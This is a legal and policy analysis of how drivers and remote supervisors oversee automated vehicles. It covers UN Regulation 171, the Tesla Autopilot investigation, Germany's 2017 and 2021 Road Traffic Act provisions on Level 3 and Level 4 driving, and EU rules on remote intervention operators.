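In January 2026, shortly after a UN working party endorsed the 02 series, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that drivers become less attentive as systems become more capable, which it calls the "automation paradox" (*UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door*, 2026). Frank Mütze, its automation specialist, points out that the driver remains fully responsible in law but may have to intervene in a split second after watching for a long time. ETSC also argues that eye tracking cannot show whether a driver looking at the road is thinking about it.

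The regulation accepts much of this argument. Its introduction warns that the better a system is, the less drivers are likely to supervise it over time, and that they may even mistake it for a fully automated one. It also acknowledges that current monitoring detects physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged. The disagreement is over whether better monitoring, warnings and instructions make up for that weakness.

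The European Commission recommended voting for the 02 series as part of a large package of vehicle rules. It argued that the package would promote technological progress, allow economies of scale and prevent the EU market from fragmenting. It also considered the package consistent with EU safety policy, but most of its stated reasons concern industry and trade.

A better safety argument for the regulation is that an approved system must ask a driver who is looking at a phone to look back at the road after five seconds, whereas a driver in an ordinary car can look at one for ten seconds without a warning. The car must also have automatic emergency braking and either a lane departure warning or a system that prevents departures. These requirements could improve safety for a driver who would have looked at the phone anyway, but the benefit is much less clear for one who does so only because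 the car is steering.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that at the January meeting China asked whether anyone had shown the earlier versions to be safe enough, and Norway raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies. The working party's chair said the group would welcome safety data. Norway supported the improved monitoring but worried that hands-free driving and system-initiated manoeuvres brought assistance too close to automated driving.

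The task force did have some research to consider. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists presentations from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, on the effectiveness of driver monitoring in May 2025 and on drivers' reactions in July 2025. But in answering China, the chair didn't address whether drivers supervise these systems well in everyday use, and the case for giving the systems more freedom depends on that.

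### The Autopilot investigation and recall

The best-known evidence from ordinary roads concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after several Teslas running on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States for a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks on drivers.

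NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. Those crashes killed 14 people. The regulator found that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact in 59 crashes, and for ten seconds or more in 19 of those. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do.

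These Tesla drivers apparently weren't paying attention to the road. They had working brakes and steering and a legal duty to use them. Many also had as much time to react as the distracted drivers in Gold and colleagues' simulator study, who still managed to brake or steer.

The figures show that drivers who can intervene at any time may still fail to do so, even when the danger is in plain view. They don't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out the occasions when a driver corrected Autopilot and nothing happened. They also come from a period when Autopilot relied heavily on detecting force on the steering wheel, a weaker check than the gaze monitoring in Regulation 171.

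On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall update was adequate, partly because cars had crashed after receiving it. Drivers could also reverse part of the update. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has since asked the regulator whether Tesla's driver monitoring works. The 43 videos do not show how common sleeping at the wheel is, but in each one the monitoring had not yet woken the driver or stopped the car.

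### When better assistance makes supervision worse

A driver whose system drifts out of its lane every few minutes gets regular practice at intervening and has a good reason to keep watching. If the system makes a dangerous mistake only once in 20,000 kilometres, an ordinary driver may have a year or more of uneventful trips before it fails, and by then has plenty of evidence that watching is unnecessary. This overreliance is a form of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when it is wrong, which also affects people who review automated decisions in other fields.

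A better system can reduce crashes even if its drivers miss a larger share of its mistakes. In an invented example, a system makes 100 dangerous mistakes per million kilometres and its drivers miss 1% of them, which results in one crash. An improved system makes only ten mistakes over the same distance. If its drivers miss 5% of them, there are 0.5 crashes per million kilometres on average, but if they miss 20%, there are two, which is more than with the old system. Judging whether the combination of system and driver is safe therefore requires considering both the system's error rate and the drivers' attentiveness.

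The takeover experiments give some reason to worry about whether drivers can supervise constantly, because people with nothing else to do could not stay alert for long and a few were very slow to take over. Regulation 157 gives such people time to respond, whereas Regulation 171 relies on them having already noticed the problem.

The law therefore gives drivers full formal control when the system's good performance makes it hardest for them to keep watching. A driver who fails to intervene may have broken a clear legal duty, but the manufacturer has designed a task that many people cannot perform for long. Holding that driver responsible does not make other drivers more attentive. Stricter monitoring can help by limiting how long drivers look away, but it does little when they are looking at the road and thinking about something else.

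### The European decision on Tesla

ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) reports that EU governments may vote on 15 December on Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", now called Tesla Assisted Driving. They may then have to decide how much supervision they consider realistic. Seven EU countries already allow the system, according to Auto Bild's *Wann entscheidet die EU über Teslas assistiertes Fahren?*.

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) objects that the vote could permit hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads based on a single national approval. That would go beyond the 02 series, which requires drivers to hold the wheel when the car starts manoeuvres on such roads. France intends to vote in favour, according to Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026). Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* reports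 that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make safety-related changes to the system.

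## Germany's 2017 law: a driver who may look away but must be ready

UN Regulation 171 requires drivers to supervise the car constantly. Since 21 June 2017, sections 1a and 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act (Straßenverkehrsgesetz, or StVG) have let the driver of a more automated car look away, provided they stay ready to take over. Before then, driving with a Level 3 system was unlawful or at least legally doubtful, according to the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

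Section 1a mainly covers the car, and section 1b covers the person in the driver's seat. Anyone who activates the automated function and uses it to control the car is still its driver, even while not steering by hand. German law therefore has no separate role for a fallback user, and the ordinary rules for drivers apply except where section 1b relaxes them.

### What the car must be able to do

The official text, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, lists six abilities. Once activated, the car's equipment must be able to:

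1. perform the driving task, including steering and speed control;
2. comply with the traffic rules addressed to drivers;
3. let the driver override it manually or deactivate it at any time;
4. recognise when the driver needs to control the car by hand;
5. tell the driver so, by a signal they can see, hear, feel or otherwise perceive, with "sufficient time reserve" before it gives up control;
6. point out any use that conflicts with the manufacturer's system description.

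The manufacturer must make a binding declaration in the system description that the car meets all six requirements. The function must also comply with international rules that apply in Germany, such as UN Regulation 157, or have an EU approval for new technology.

The law's six requirements do not include stopping safely if the driver fails to respond, so a car could meet all of them and still switch off after giving its warning. Arzt and Ruth-Schumacher (2017), in *Überführen hoch- oder vollautomatisierter Fahrzeuge in den „risikominimalen Zustand“*, looked to product liability and approval law for the requirements on such a stop. Regulation 157 now requires every car approved under it to be able to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre, so the omission matters less than it did in 2017.

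The statute is stricter on overrides than Regulation 157, which lets the system delay deactivation during an emergency manoeuvre and suppress an input that would cause a collision. The statute requires only that the driver can override the system "or" deactivate it, so a car that delays deactivation still complies if the driver can override it. If the system delayed deactivation and suppressed the driver's input at the same moment, the car would comply with the regulation but apparently not with the statute. A court would probably try to reconcile the two, since section 1a refers to the international rules.

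The statute gives no figure for the "sufficient time reserve", so drivers cannot tell from it how long they have to take over. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that the bill did not define when a takeover request was timely. Lawmakers would have struggled to justify a number in 2017, because they had no experience of such cars on German roads and the time a driver needs depends on the situation and on what the driver is doing.

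vzbv also objected that the bill left "intended use" undefined, although section 1a permits automated driving only when the driver uses the function as intended. A driver may not use a motorway system on a country road, for example, as Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) explains. In practice, the manufacturer's system description largely determines what the intended use is. A manufacturer that excludes heavy rain or roadworks therefore adds to the situations in which the driver must take over. vzbv wanted the law to require technical measures that keep drivers to the intended use, but the statute requires only that the system point out misuse.

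The 2017 text referred to "highly or fully automated" driving, which in today's terms covers only Level 3. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), the bill behind a wider reform of the Act, shortened that phrase to "automated" and left the driver's duties unchanged. The reform took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Denner's *Points trading banned* (2026).

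### The right to turn away

Section 1b(1) lets the driver turn away from the traffic and from controlling the car, but they must remain "ready to perceive" (wahrnehmungsbereit) so that they can meet their duty to take over at any time.

The government's original draft included the driver's duty to take back control but not the right to turn away from driving. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, complained in 2017 that the draft shifted much of the remaining risk onto the driver and needed fundamental revision. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, then added that right.

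Without that right, a court could find a driver negligent for reading at the wheel even if the car was driving well. The government's later evaluation of the two sections, *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (Bundesregierung, 2021), explains that drivers who keep to the conditions can turn away without risking an accusation of negligence. This protection does not cover assistance systems, so looking away while using a Level 2 system may still be negligent.

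The statute does not list permitted activities, but its readiness condition seems to allow those that occupy the eyes, as long as the driver can still notice sound and movement. A driver who is reading or answering emails can still hear an alarm and feel the car lurch. A sleeping driver cannot be relied on to respond, and one wearing noise-cancelling headphones may miss a siren. Regulation 157's availability check does not enforce this distinction, because a driver wearing headphones still blinks and moves normally.

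Section 1c required the transport ministry to evaluate the rules after the end of 2019, but ordinary drivers had no experience with them to draw on. When the report appeared in April 2021, Germany had registered no cars with such a function, and the government knew of no application to approve one. It suggested that this was partly because there was no international technical standard before Regulation 157.

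### When the driver must take over

Section 1b(2) requires the driver to take back control without delay either when the system demands it or when the driver recognises, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer exist.

According to the government's evaluation, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which a court has to judge case by case. Taking four seconds is probably culpable if the driver is finishing an email, but probably not if the driver is putting down a laptop and checking the mirrors. This standard allows time for a careful handover, which many participants in the takeover experiments did not make.

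The law's weakness is that drivers learn only afterwards whether they were quick enough. Regulation 157's ten-second wait does not entitle them to take the full ten seconds, so a court could find that a driver who took over after seven seconds had responded too late.

The duty to respond to obvious circumstances is harder to apply. The driver has to notice a change and realise that it takes the car outside its intended use, which requires some knowledge of the system description. The test is partly objective, so a driver who noticed nothing can still be in breach. It is also somewhat circular, because how alert the driver must be and what they should notice each depend on the other.

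A strict reading would require drivers to look up regularly to check for problems. On a more lenient reading, circumstances are obvious only if they would get the attention of someone legitimately looking elsewhere. The lenient reading fits the statute better, because a right to turn away would be of little use to a driver who had to keep checking the road.

### A burst tyre, a police signal and a silent failure

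A burst tyre is the easiest case, because even a driver who is reading can be expected to notice the bang and the pull to one side. A slow puncture may give no such sign, so a driver looking at a screen has little reason to suspect one until the car displays a warning.

It may still be unclear what a driver who notices the burst tyre should do. Regulation 157 treats a loss of tyre pressure as a severe failure, so the car may already be stopping itself when the driver looks up. Grabbing the wheel with a phone still in one hand could be more dangerous than letting the car finish stopping. Section 1b makes no exception for a car that is already handling the failure, although a court could decide that a driver who waited a moment had not culpably delayed.

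Whether a police officer's signal is obvious to the driver depends on how it reaches them. A siren behind the car or an officer knocking on the window in a traffic jam is obvious even to someone who is reading. A raised hand at the roadside is not, because the driver has to be watching the road to see it.

Under Section 1a, the system must obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers, including police directions. The states evidently wanted more certainty for driverless vehicles. In a 2021 paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag, they asked for an express rule that such vehicles must recognise and follow an officer's signals, particularly at junctions.

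Suppose the driver looks up and sees the officer. If the system description excludes police directions, the driver must recognise that the intended use has ended and take over. If the description does not mention them, section 1b arguably does not require a takeover, because the car is still within its intended use. The driver would still have to obey the officer, because they are still the driver under section 1a.

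A sensor failure without a warning is the hardest case. If the radar stops detecting stationary vehicles, the car still drives normally on an empty road, so even a driver who is watching may have no sign of the failure. The problem becomes obvious only when the car does something strange, such as drifting across lane markings, braking for no reason or making other drivers honk.

By then, the driver may have very little time. At 95 km/h, a car travels 72 metres in the average takeover time that Zhang and colleagues found. It would make little sense to blame the driver for not noticing the failure earlier, because section 1a requires the system itself to recognise when the driver is needed. If the system fails without alerting the driver, that is evidence that the car lacked an ability its manufacturer had declared.

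A driver who is allowed to look away can therefore reasonably be expected to notice a bang, a violent movement or a persistent siren, but not a danger that only someone watching the road would see. Even when they notice one of these signs, section 1b may require them to act before they understand what has happened.

### The Ethics Commission's rule on abrupt handovers

In June 2017, the month the law took effect, former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio's federal Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules. Rule 17 requires designers of highly automated cars to make an abrupt handover to the driver practically unnecessary, and to adapt the system to how people communicate instead of demanding more of the driver. Rule 19 requires the car to reach a safe state in an emergency without human help.

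The rules are not binding, and section 1b is only partly consistent with them. The "sufficient time reserve" serves the same purpose as Rule 17. But the duty to respond to obvious circumstances applies even when the system has given no notice, which is when a handover is likely to be most abrupt.

There is a good argument for keeping the duty as a backstop, since a driver who looks up and sees the car heading for a barrier should have to intervene. This justifies a duty to act on what the driver has recognised, but it is a much weaker reason to hold them responsible for something they missed while the law allowed them to look away.

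### Who pays and who has to prove it

Crash victims can claim compensation before these questions are answered. Under section 7 of the Act, the car's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for injury and damage arising from the car's operation. The main exception is force majeure, which, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, does not normally cover a fault in the automation. Victims can also claim directly from the insurer that provides the car's compulsory cover.

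Section 18 also makes the driver liable, but only for fault. It presumes fault unless the driver proves that they took the necessary care. The burden of proof therefore depends on who is claiming against whom.

| Claim or charge | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|
| Victim against keeper | The victim proves that the car's operation caused the harm; the keeper can try to prove force majeure |
| Victim against driver | The driver has to disprove fault |
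| Victim or insurer against manufacturer | The claimant generally proves the defect, the harm and the link between them |
| Criminal charge against driver | The prosecution proves fault, with no presumption to help it |

Suppose a car runs into stationary traffic while its driver is reading, and the system has issued no demand. The driver can point out that section 1b allowed them to read. To rebut the presumption, they must also show that no obvious circumstances required them to take over. That may be difficult if nobody else was in the car to confirm what they could hear or feel. Britain instead gives the person in this position immunity for how the car drives.

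Section 63a requires the car to store its position and the time, taken from satellite navigation, whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system tells the driver to take over, or a technical fault occurs. The keeper must arrange for the data to reach third parties who need them for a claim arising from a crash. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in a crash.

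Like those from the recorder that Regulation 157 requires, these records need not show what the driver was doing after a demand. They also contain little evidence of obvious circumstances, because they need not include a siren, a bang or the driver's view of the road. If the system does not detect a sensor failure, the records may contain no fault entry.

Section 12 limits how much a victim can claim under the Act. The usual limits are €5 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage. According to Gen Re, a reinsurance company, the 2017 law raised them to €10 million and €2 million for damage caused by automated driving. A victim with very large losses may therefore need evidence that the system was driving. The limits do not apply to a negligence claim under the civil code, but the victim must then prove fault.

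An injured driver is in a weaker position than other victims. Under section 8, the keeper is not strictly liable to people who were helping to operate the car, and under section 1a, a person using the function is still driving. If no other vehicle shares the blame, an injured driver who was reading may have to prove a claim against the manufacturer.

Lawmakers did not adopt a proposal to make manufacturers strictly liable, according to Gen Re. After paying a victim, an insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Wern and Lenzen (2025), cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, find that such claims often fail because the systems are complex and claimants have limited access to the data. A new EU directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and eases the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a defect excessively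 difficult to prove.

### No rulings, and disagreement among lawyers

No German court appears to have published a judgment on when circumstances are obvious enough to require a takeover. When the Wissenschaftliche Dienste described the driver's duties in May 2026, they relied on a legal commentary and cited no court decision. Few cars have had the systems, and many disputes need never reach a court because insurers compensate victims without having to establish fault.

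Legal writers disagree about how well the law works. In the traffic-law journal NZV in 2017, Jan-Erik Schirmer advised drivers to keep their eyes open and called the amendment a "Montagsstück", roughly a botched job. In the same journal in 2024, Stöber, Möller and Willmer expect the cost of crashes to move from vehicle keepers and their insurers to manufacturers, which would partly address the Bundesrat's complaint about drivers.

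The Wissenschaftliche Dienste consider German liability law among the most modern for automated driving, because the keeper's liability leaves no gap in the protection of victims. This is a strong advantage, but it does not resolve Schirmer's criticism, because a victim can receive full compensation while the driver still faces a criminal investigation over what they should have noticed.

### Mercedes Drive Pilot and BMW Personal Pilot

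The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's vehicle approval authority, has approved two Level 3 systems, both under Regulation 157.

| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | S-Class, EQS | 7 Series, i7 |
| Top speed | 60 km/h at first, 95 km/h since 2025 | 60 km/h |
| Extra cost | About €6,000 | About €6,000 |

Drive Pilot can reach 95 km/h only in the right-hand lane of a motorway, behind another vehicle. A driver who wants to overtake has to do so manually.

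Both manufacturers let drivers watch a film or answer emails but tell them to remain able to take over. Mercedes rules out sleeping, leaving the driver's seat and looking backwards for long periods. Drivers can follow these clear instructions, and a camera can largely check that they do. A general instruction to respond to obvious problems is much harder to follow, because a driver may use the system for years without encountering such a problem.

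No serious crash in Germany with either system driving appears to have been publicly reported. This is weak evidence of how well drivers take over, because nobody has published how many cars have the systems or how far the systems have driven. The Federal Statistical Office told the Wissenschaftliche Dienste that it had no figures on the use of Level 3 cars, and the KBA's registration numbers do not show which cars have the option.

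Both manufacturers have since pulled back from Level 3. heise's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift* reports that the revised S-Class comes without Drive Pilot. BMW announced in early 2026 that it would drop Personal Pilot L3 from the 7 Series. Cars that already have the systems remain on the road.

The reported reasons are mainly commercial. BMW said customer demand was too low for the cost of the system, which needed expensive sensors and computers but could be used only in limited conditions. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* gives similar reasons for Mercedes, along with changes among its suppliers. The driver's remaining legal duties may also have reduced what customers would pay for the right to look away, though neither company is reported to have said so.

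Mercedes is still working on a Level 3 system, for speeds of up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto, but for now it is concentrating on assistance. In November 2026, the KBA approved MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, a Level 2 system that can follow a whole navigation route, including turns at junctions and stops at traffic lights. Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving*, reports that selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich will get it from December and that a general launch in Germany is planned for the first half of 2027.

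The new system works on many more roads than Drive Pilot, but section 1b gives its driver no right to look away. A driver used to reading behind a lorry at 95 km/h will have to watch the road again, even though the new car seems able to do more by itself.

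## Germany's 2021 law: remote supervisors of driverless vehicles

Sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2021, allow a vehicle to operate without a driver, whereas the 2017 law requires a driver in the car who stays ready. Each driverless vehicle must have a technical supervisor (Technische Aufsicht), a natural person who can deactivate the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle may not perform without permission. The supervisor usually works remotely and does not steer.

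The sections cover what SAE calls Level 4. In its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), the government assumed that private individuals would not own these vehicles in the foreseeable future. The bill's cost estimates therefore concern commercial keepers, such as companies running shuttles.

### Permission to drive without a driver

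The vehicle must have the technical abilities listed in section 1e, an operating permit from the KBA, an approved operating area and an ordinary registration. Since the 2026 reform, an EU type approval can replace the KBA permit. The federal government's reform bill did not change the supervisor's definition or duties.

An operating area is a defined part of the public road network. The implementing ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022), sets out the details. The keeper proposes the area and must prove that the supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres there at any time. If that is no longer certain, the authority must revoke its approval. A route through a valley with no mobile reception would therefore be hard to approve.

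### One intervention, step by step

Suppose a removal van is blocking the lane of a driverless shuttle, and the only way round it crosses a solid white line.

1. **The shuttle stops.** If it could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition, the state in which a minimum risk manoeuvre ends. It stands in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on.
2. **It proposes a way forward.** The shuttle alerts the supervisor, suggests possible manoeuvres and sends the data needed to judge them.
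3. **The supervisor contacts the passengers.** They must do this without delay and take any steps needed to keep traffic safe.
4. **The supervisor investigates.** Before ending the minimal risk condition, they must find out what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and document the result.
5. **The supervisor decides.** They may approve a manoeuvre only if the data let them judge the situation and the manoeuvre does not endanger road safety.
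6. **The shuttle drives.** It steers around the van by itself and remains responsible for detecting oncoming traffic.

If no proposal is acceptable, the supervisor can leave the shuttle where it is or deactivate it, which also puts it in a minimal risk condition. If a defect caused the stop, the AFGBV requires the supervisor to drive the shuttle manually until the defect is repaired. If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, the operator must get it off the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards using the stored data.

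Parliament made the fifth step more demanding. Under the government's draft, the supervisor had to approve a manoeuvre as soon as the vehicle displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. Read literally, this could have obliged a supervisor to approve a manoeuvre they considered dangerous. The transport committee's amendments, set out in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), added the duty to evaluate the manoeuvre and the condition about road safety.

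The supervisor can sometimes specify a manoeuvre for the vehicle to carry out, instead of choosing from the vehicle's proposals. Section 1e(3) allows this design for other problems that the vehicle cannot handle alone. For example, a supervisor might tell a shuttle blocked by a fallen tree to reverse to the last junction and turn left. The vehicle must request this instruction with "sufficient time reserve". The 2017 law uses the same phrase for drivers, and neither law specifies a length of time.

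### An instruction the vehicle must refuse

Section 1e(2) of the Act requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, whether or not they are taking part in traffic, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition instead of carrying it out.

This protects people from a supervisor who has misread a camera image or has not seen a child behind a parked car. But a false detection can also block a sensible instruction. If the system misclassifies a drifting plastic bag as a person, the supervisor cannot override the detection, and the vehicle may stay where it is until someone arrives to move it.

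The vehicle can override a supervisor's order to drive but not a deactivation, which must be possible at any time, so the supervisor can always make the vehicle stop. This is sensible because a mistaken order to stop is usually less dangerous than a mistaken order to drive, although stopping on a level crossing would be an exception.

The transport committee gave passengers the power to deactivate the vehicle too. They do not need a driving licence or training to do so, and they may notice things the supervisor cannot, such as smoke in the cabin.

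### Duties, qualifications and liability

Besides evaluating manoeuvres and contacting passengers, the supervisor must assess the vehicle's status signals and take any necessary safety measures. They must also deactivate automated driving without delay when the vehicle indicates that this is necessary.

That last duty depends on the vehicle detecting the problem. The supervisor may deactivate the vehicle at any time, but the Act does not expressly list a duty to look for faults that the vehicle has not reported. A shuttle that mistakes a cycle path for a road might send no alert, so the supervisor may have no reason to check. The 2017 law requires a driver to respond to obvious circumstances, such as cyclists shouting, which a supervisor in an office would not hear.

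The AFGBV sets four requirements for supervisors:

- a degree or state technician's qualification in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
- training by the vehicle's manufacturer;
- a driving licence for the vehicle's class;
- personal reliability, which more than three penalty points rule out.

Bitkom, the German digital industry association, objected in its response *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022) that large fleets would need to divide up the work and that requiring degrees of everyone who helped would have no safety benefit. The ordinance now lets a supervisor use helpers who have three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train these helpers at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions.

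Helpers with a suitable driving licence may approve manoeuvres, so the engineer who holds the post might not be the one who decides. This need not make the decision worse, because judging whether a shuttle can safely pass a van depends more on experience of traffic than on a degree in electrical engineering. The annual test is more relevant than either.

According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, supervisors are liable under the general negligence rule in section 823 of the civil code. Unlike drivers, they are not presumed to be at fault, so a victim who sues one has to prove a negligent breach of duty. Most victims would have little reason to sue the supervisor, because they can still claim from the keeper's insurer without proving fault.

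This liability rule is fair to supervisors, who depend on the data the vehicle sends. But it also gives them a reason to be cautious, because approving a manoeuvre on the basis of a blurred image may be negligent, while declining it complies with the Act. Declining delays the passengers and the traffic behind the stationary vehicle.

In its February 2026 position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten*, Bitkom asks that companies, as well as natural persons, be allowed to act as technical supervisor. This would make it easier to run shifts and large fleets. It could also place responsibility with the party that sets staffing levels, which an individual supervisor may not control. The drawback is that the tracing condition requires a particular person to understand the vehicle and accept responsibility for it, and the law would no longer ensure that there was one.

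### No constant monitoring and no fixed limit on vehicles

The supervisor does not have to monitor the vehicle constantly. Section 1e requires the vehicle to handle its driving task without such monitoring or a driver's intervention. For trials of autonomous functions, however, the AFGBV requires a technical supervisor to be on site and monitor the operation constantly.

Sections 1d to 1g of the Act and the AFGBV's provisions on keepers and supervisors do not limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. The keeper must provide suitable rooms and computer systems, and the authority that approves the operating area can attach conditions to ensure adequate staffing. An authority could probably use this power to set a limit, but others might not.

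A simple queueing calculation with invented figures shows why the number matters. Suppose each vehicle asks for help once every two hours and each request takes two minutes on average. A supervisor with 30 vehicles then receives 15 requests an hour and is busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average wait before the supervisor starts on a request is the handling time multiplied by the busy share and divided by the idle share:

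2 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 2 minutes

With 54 vehicles, the supervisor is busy 90% of the time:

2 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 18 minutes

The fleet has less than doubled, but the average wait is nine times as long. The calculation leaves out that a supervisor with a growing queue has a reason to approve proposals faster.

Requests can arrive together, because a burst water main or failed traffic lights can stop many vehicles at once. If all 30 vehicles requested help in the same minute, the last would wait almost an hour. Something similar happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo reported that its vehicles passed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but that a surge of requests created a backlog and some late responses added to the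 congestion.

A staffing limit based on an ordinary day would not have prevented this. A better rule might require the keeper to show how long vehicles would wait for help during a foreseeable emergency and to have a plan for bringing in more people.

### Approving a manoeuvre and driving remotely

When a technical supervisor approves a route around a van, the vehicle steers and brakes itself. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person in a control centre steers and brakes over a wireless link while watching live images from the vehicle, as Bird & Bird's *Germany* explains.

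Remote driving has its own ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). It took effect on 1 December 2025 and is limited to five years. CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren* describes it as a framework for trying out the technology under uniform national rules. The vehicle needs no automated driving system, because a human drives it. The Berlin company Vay plans to deliver rental cars to customers' doors by remote control, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

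The Wissenschaftliche Dienste note that a remote driver can take control of an autonomous vehicle. For example, a remote driver could move a shuttle that cannot find a safe way past an obstacle, if the vehicle and the operator meet the requirements of the remote-driving ordinance.

Communication delay affects the two roles differently. If images and commands together take a quarter of a second to travel between the vehicle and the control centre, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 metres in that time, which adds to a remote driver's stopping distance. If the link fails for two seconds, the vehicle covers 28 metres without human control.

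For a supervisor deciding whether a stationary shuttle may cross a white line, a quarter-second delay hardly matters compared with the time the decision takes. If the supervisor studies the scene for 20 seconds, a pedestrian walking at normal speed can move 28 metres, so the first images may be badly out of date. The supervisor can therefore approve only the general plan, and the vehicle has to deal with anyone in its way when it sets off.

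### The narrower EU role

The European Union has its own rules for approving fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The 2022 text allows a "remote intervention operator" to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill. The operator may also deactivate the system, request a minimum risk manoeuvre or change the route, but "shall not drive" the vehicle. The regulation has since been amended, with a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026.

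| | German technical supervisor | EU remote intervention operator (2022 text) | Remote driver in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who performs the dynamic driving task? | The vehicle | The vehicle | The person |
| How does the person influence manoeuvres? | Approves a proposal or specifies a manoeuvre | Confirms a proposal at a standstill | Steers, brakes and accelerates |
| Is the role compulsory? | Yes, for every driverless vehicle in regular operation | Only if the system's safety concept includes it | Only when someone drives the vehicle remotely |

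If a minimum risk manoeuvre leaves a vehicle in a bad place, the EU rules allow the operator to ask the system to move it to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, moving 50 metres takes 30 seconds.

Germany's rules avoid the handover problem that affects Level 3 cars. Vehicles with both a driver's seat and a fully automated mode may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so a passenger who wants to drive has time to wake up properly and look around.

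EU approval covers a vehicle's technology, but member states can still regulate how operators run the vehicle. Germany's requirement for a supervisor therefore still applies to vehicles with EU approval. The handover provisions of UN Regulation 185 mainly concern users in the vehicle.

### When the connection fails

If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition by itself. The Act does not specify how long the link may be down before the vehicle must do this. A strict reading would make a shuttle stop whenever it lost its signal for a second under a bridge, while a lenient one might let it continue to the next stop.

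Bitkom's *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren & Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2021) listed the forced stop and the requirement that deactivation be possible at any time among its objections to the draft. The first objection has some merit. The vehicle is supposed to drive safely without supervision, so a lost connection does not in itself make its driving worse, and a network failure could leave a whole fleet standing in the road. The supervisor might then be unable to approve a manoeuvre or even speak to the passengers.

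But without the link, nobody outside the vehicle can stop it, and an empty vehicle has no passengers who could. Lawmakers accepted the risk of many unnecessary stops to avoid the risk of a vehicle that no human could reach. Tolerating short, harmless interruptions would reduce the number of stops without giving up the principle.

### Approval as weak control

Rödl & Partner's *Innovationspapier autonomes Fahren*, a consultancy's paper on the draft law, points out that the supervisor can only approve or specify manoeuvres and deactivate the vehicle, which plans and carries out all the steering itself. This control is arguably weak, because the vehicle determines when to contact the supervisor, which manoeuvres to propose and what data to send. If it has failed to detect a cyclist, its proposed route may lead towards the cyclist, and the data may not show the cyclist either. A supervisor who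 has approved 200 good proposals in a row may also stop examining them closely, the same automation bias that affects drivers of Level 2 cars.

The reply is that people decide best when they have time and good information. Drivers in the takeover experiments had to act within seconds, but a supervisor of a stationary shuttle can take a minute to look at the scene and does not have to steer. People may also be better than software at recognising that a police officer is waving the shuttle through, or that the removal van will leave soon.

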